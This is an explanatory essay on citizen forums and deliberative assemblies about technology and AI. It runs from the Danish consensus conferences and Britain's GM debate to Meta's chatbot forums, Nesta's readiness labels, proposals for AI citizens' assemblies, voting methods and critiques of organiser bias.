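Denmark was early to hold citizen forums on new technology. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held consensus conferences of about 15 citizens. The Board invited a random sample of adults to apply and chose a varied panel from those who did. The panel spent two weekends preparing, decided which questions to ask and helped choose the experts. It then questioned the experts in public over several days and wrote a report for politicians and the press. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and farming, parliament excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a new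 research programme.

The Danish panels had unusual control over their agenda, and the Board's link to parliament gave them an audience. But 15 people are too few to represent a population statistically. A minority of 5% of the population has a 46% chance of having no member on a randomly chosen panel of that size. The conferences also depended on political support, and the Danish government ended the Board's public funding after 2011.

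Britain held a much larger public debate in 2003, before ministers decided whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government paid for the debate, called GM Nation?, and an independent board ran it. More than 600 public meetings took place in about six weeks, and people returned almost 37,000 questionnaires. Among respondents, 54% said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

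Anyone could attend these meetings, so they attracted people who already cared about the subject. As a check, the organisers recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and had them meet twice, with two weeks in between to find out more. This group began with less settled opinions. As its members learned more, they accepted that GM crops might have some benefits, for instance in medicine, but they also became more worried about the risks.

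A team of academics led by Tom Horlick-Jones carried out the official evaluation. It included a survey of 1,363 people soon after the debate, in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither opposed nor supported it. The questions differed from those in the debate, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the evaluators concluded that outright opposition was probably less common than the debate had suggested. They also criticised the debate's tight timetable and budget, and thought it had largely failed to reach people who were not already interested.

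In March 2004, ministers rejected a general ban and approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, soon gave up on growing it in Britain. The debate took place before the decision, as a forum on releasing an AI system would need to, but had no formal power over the result. The evaluation shows why an AI developer should not treat a public meeting or an online protest as a sample of the public.

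### Meta's forums on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab held one of the largest deliberative polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online discussion among 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. Software ran the small groups, managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had said little.

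These are some of the results before and after the discussions:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| They should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
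| A chatbot should state that it is a machine in every reply | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
| Participant has used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot | 62% → 74% | 62% → 69% | 64% → 74% | 60% → 71% |

The participants became stricter about data but less keen on a reminder in every reply, with many coming to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. They seem to have thought about what using such a product would be like. Many had also tried a chatbot for the first time, so taking part probably left them slightly better prepared for AI.

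However, the forum did not clearly change most opinions. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 questions in each country. Changes in opinion differed significantly between the two groups on 11 questions in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. About two of the 36 would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone, so the American result is weak evidence that discussion changed minds. An unchanged opinion can still be informative, since people who keep a view after hearing the arguments against it presumably hold it more firmly than people who have never heard them.

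Recruitment was a greater weakness. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the rest to the control group. In the end, 9% of the people interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and YouGov did weight the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education. But 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot in 2023, whereas Pew found that only 33% of American adults had done so a year later. The forum therefore probably attracted people who were more interested in AI than most.

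The control group doesn't solve this problem, because it came from the same volunteers. The comparison is also imperfect because only 39% of the people invited to the discussions completed them, while 74% of the control group completed both surveys. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have been more open to changing their minds from the start.

Meta held a second forum in October 2024 with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants wanted AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) to fit their culture and respond to emotional cues. They also favoured letting agents remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls. Meta connected the findings to its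 plans for "personal superintelligence" in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, though the forum was about much more ordinary products.

### Forums on agents and on AI law

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a joint forum for several companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before completing an action.

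The participants' conclusions are useful guidance on the conditions of a release, but they don't amount to permission for one, because participants judged types of task rather than a particular agent with a known error rate. Someone who accepts an agent that pays bills with her approval might change her mind on learning that it sends one payment in 200 to the wrong account.

The companies have disclosed little about what they did with these results. Meta wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that its teams were reviewing the 2023 findings to help plan future work, and it later promised more information about how it used them. Meta's March 2026 overview names one product change, a tool for muting speech in virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on bullying. Its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but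 no resulting changes. Cohere's chief AI officer said the agent forum underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. Companies may have made other changes without announcing them, but outsiders cannot check.

A forum is also unlikely to decide a particular release, because under Meta's rules a suitable topic affects a whole category of governance and not just a single product.

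Forums about legislation are more directly connected to public authority. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how the lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Larger control groups answered only the surveys. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for the national group and 14 for Colorado, so only large differences between the two groups would be meaningful.

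British forums have mostly been about specific public uses of AI. ai@cam, a Cambridge University programme, and its partners held discussions in Cambridge and Liverpool in September 2024 on AI in policing, education, energy and health. Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviewed nine deliberative studies, 14 surveys and several sets of interviews. Findings from the different methods matched on several points, including public demand for independent regulation with real powers. Discussion helped bring out finer distinctions. For example, a member of one citizens' council thought it uncontroversial to use a fingerprint or face scan to get money from a bank, but controversial for the police to identify people in the street this way.

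### A label for social readiness

Nesta, the British innovation charity, has developed the closest thing to a test of public readiness before deployment. *The AI Social Readiness process* describes how it works for AI tools in public services. An independent expert first assesses a tool against a standard list of risks. Nesta uses the assessment to make short videos, which reviewers check for accuracy and balance. Groups of people then watch the videos, discuss the tool's benefits, risks and possible safeguards, and answer questions about whether and how public bodies should use it. Nesta summarises the results on a one-page label and publishes a longer report with the developer's reply.

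The first tool was Consult, which a British government team built to sort responses to public consultations. Over two weeks in 2025, 144 people discussed it in 18 groups. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) found that 67% thought Consult would improve consultations, but only 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and 29% disagreed. Most participants (85%) considered human oversight necessary. More than three-quarters were still concerned that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent this. The share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%, a net gain of about 16 people.

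The second label covered Magic Notes, which records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83% of a group reflecting the general public felt positive about it, as did 75% of 36 people receiving social care. Nesta ran separate sessions for the people receiving care, who have more at stake. They were more likely than the general group to mention that social workers' handwritten notes were often inaccurate too, and they wanted to help check the summaries. A general population sample would have included too few of them to reveal these differences.

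The label measures acceptance well because participants judge a real tool after learning how it works. It also improves their understanding, but it doesn't measure how well the rest of the country understands the tool or test whether social workers will notice a false sentence in a summary. A developer would need separate tests of users' skill and institutions' defences before describing society as ready.

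Under Nesta's rules, Consult's label stops being valid and the tool needs a new assessment if its developers remove human checks, let it make recommendations, or make changes that reduce its accuracy or security. Under a similar rule, a chatbot developer could not rely on the approval of last year's model to release one that can act on its own.

But the label is only advisory, so a public body can use a tool whatever its score. More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the public assessed it, and some participants asked why nobody had consulted them sooner. Nesta disclosed that the project's advisory group included people from the organisations behind both tools. Developers can supply useful technical information, but a label that carried legal weight would need to be more independent of them.

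The timing seems manageable. Each Magic Notes workshop lasted about three and a half hours, and the discussions about Consult took two weeks. Preparing videos and analysing the answers takes longer, but a developer that spends months testing a model could run this process alongside its technical tests, at least for major releases.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed giving a citizens' assembly a much larger role, helping to set the pace of the most advanced AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They and Andrew Sorota had made a related case for global deliberation in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

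Landemore and Tang begin with the fear that whoever slows down first will lose. They think this situation is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, than to the prisoner's dilemma many people see in it, where each side does better by racing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each can catch a hare alone, but a hare is a much smaller meal. All of them prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

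Suppose two countries each get 4 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. A country that races while the other slows down gets 3, and the one that slows down alone gets nothing. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, its expected results are:

- Slowing down: 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing down is better if *p* is greater than two-thirds. In this situation, good evidence about what the other country is doing could end the race without a world government to enforce an agreement. Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need a way to verify each other's behaviour and a witness they all find credible. They don't think evaluators the companies hire can reassure a rival government.

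If winning the race is worth more, say 5 points for racing alone, then racing is better at every value of *p* and trust no longer solves the problem. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because an unsafe race could ruin the winner too. An official who expects the winner to gain lasting military power would use different numbers. An assembly might influence how leaders see these stakes, but holding one could not by itself make the situation a stag hunt.

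The assembly also could not inspect a data centre. It would depend on technical evaluators for evidence, and on governments and companies to act on its conclusions. It could add a group of people with no competitive lead or financial stake to protect, who could say publicly how much risk they were willing to accept.

### Voting on whether to use AI at all

A different proposal would involve the public before anyone builds the system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into a decision. It identifies points in AI development where the people affected could make decisions together. The first decision is whether to develop and use an AI system for a given purpose at all. The paper adds that the best solution to a problem may involve no technology.

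Putting this decision first would let people object before a developer commits itself. As with consultation, this is easier for a system with a single purpose than for a general chatbot. People might authorise voice imitation for audiobooks, for example, but publishing the model's weights would also make it available for fraud.

The voting method matters too. Suppose an assembly of 100 people ranks three options for a new model:

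| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Release to everyone | Selected partners only | Hold back |
| 35 | Hold back | Selected partners only | Release to everyone |
| 25 | Selected partners only | Hold back | Release to everyone |

If each member votes for one option, general release wins with 40 votes, although 60 members rank it last. If the members compare the options in pairs, restricted release beats general release 60 to 40 and holding back 65 to 35. An organiser who chose the first method could announce that the assembly had backed general release. Bachmann and colleagues recommend judging such methods against explicit principles. They also want a democratic decision on how much weight to give each group of participants, perhaps made by a deliberative council with expert advice.

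### Arguments about direct public authority

Himmelreich, who objects to the cost of wider participation in AI decisions, also doubts that most AI development needs democratic approval, since companies routinely launch products without a public vote. He considers new participatory bodies partly redundant because legislatures and regulators already exist, and he warns that a popular decision can still be morally wrong.

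These are good reasons not to hold an assembly on every chatbot, but they are less convincing for a model that could seriously endanger people who never use it. An assembly would also be less redundant than claimed, since the US Congress has yet to pass a law that lets a regulator block dangerous models. An assembly could advise Congress on how much risk such a law should allow, and courts could still protect minorities from a decision that violated their rights.

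The writer Andy Masley has a related worry about majorities. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he imagines a town where 80% of residents are Catholic and a vote decides whether the Muslim minority may build a mosque. A majority that disliked AI could similarly take a useful product away from the roughly one in four Americans who use chatbots every day. But Masley does support democratic control over extreme risks, such as easy access to very powerful weapons. This suggests it is reasonable to let an assembly decide which dangers people may impose on others, but not whether other people's chatbots are worthwhile.

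Mini-publics also have a problem with authorisation, since voters can neither choose nor remove their members. Petit and Oleart, who observed European panels on technology, cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont's criticism that mini-publics ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* favours focusing instead on the lasting groups through which people already take part in politics. An assembly can reduce the problem by reporting to a legislature or putting its recommendation to a referendum. Ireland did both on abortion after a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the law in 2017. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change the following year.

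Citizens' assemblies can be slow. The Irish process took about a year and a half, and in that time an AI company may release several models. But the question of how much risk people will accept changes more slowly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends assemblies for this kind of question and not for diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could set a limit once and review it every year, while experts check each new model against it.

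In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a faster plan with three levels. AI chatbots would first interview huge numbers of people around the world and help draft a set of principles within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions. Finally, national assemblies and a global assembly could approve or replace it. The first level would rely on the companies that the September proposal is meant to keep at a distance. Landemore acknowledges that the models might distort what people tell them, and wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly so that companies don't own the process.

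Whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can influence the conclusions. The clearest evidence comes from *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), an observational study of a panel of 60 citizens that the Belgian government held over three weekends in 2024. Instead of an initial briefing on AI, the organisers gave participants a list of films, series and books, including books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none came from critical groups that campaign on digital rights or labour.

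When participants turned out to be quite critical of AI, the organisers changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. The panel's final texts mentioned many risks but mostly supported investment and European leadership in AI. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", which means using citizens to make an existing policy look democratic. At an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds, the organisers showed a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without an opposing view. In the last working session, a participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

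Observation like this is a good way to see how organisers influence a discussion, but it cannot show what the Belgian panel would have concluded with different experts. Some participants may have wanted more investment anyway. A fairer design would let opposing groups write the briefing together and let participants call their own witnesses, as the Danish panels did. Organisers could also split a panel at random, give each half a different but accurate briefing, and see whether their conclusions differ. If they do, a government should be careful about relying on either half's conclusions.

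Some facts about a dangerous model would help criminals if they leaked, and an assembly of 100 strangers can't be relied on to keep them secret. But its members don't need to know how an attack works to judge how much risk to accept. Testers could tell them, for example, that a model would let an unskilled person do what now takes a small team of experts, and estimate how many people might be harmed. A smaller panel with security clearance could check that the testers had summarized their findings honestly. The assembly would still have to trust the testers, so neither the developer nor a government that wants the model released should be able to choose them on its own.

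An assembly in one country cannot represent everyone affected by a model released worldwide. Each country could decide for itself whether to allow a hosted model, because developers can block access by location, at least roughly, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. But if a model's weights can be downloaded, one country's approval in effect decides for all the others.

Several groups have therefore planned global forums. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes five possible designs, from citizens' panels that feed into international summits to a global assembly with local assemblies around it. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, though its first topic would be climate change.

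A global assembly would need rules on representation that powerful countries might reject. If 1,000 seats followed population, India and China would each have about 175 and the United States about 42. American officials probably wouldn't let such a body decide how quickly American companies can proceed, and Chinese members might not be free to disagree with their government. Landemore suggests reporting results by region, so that an average doesn't hide differences. That would be more honest than reporting a single global result, but someone would still have to decide what happens when the regions disagree.
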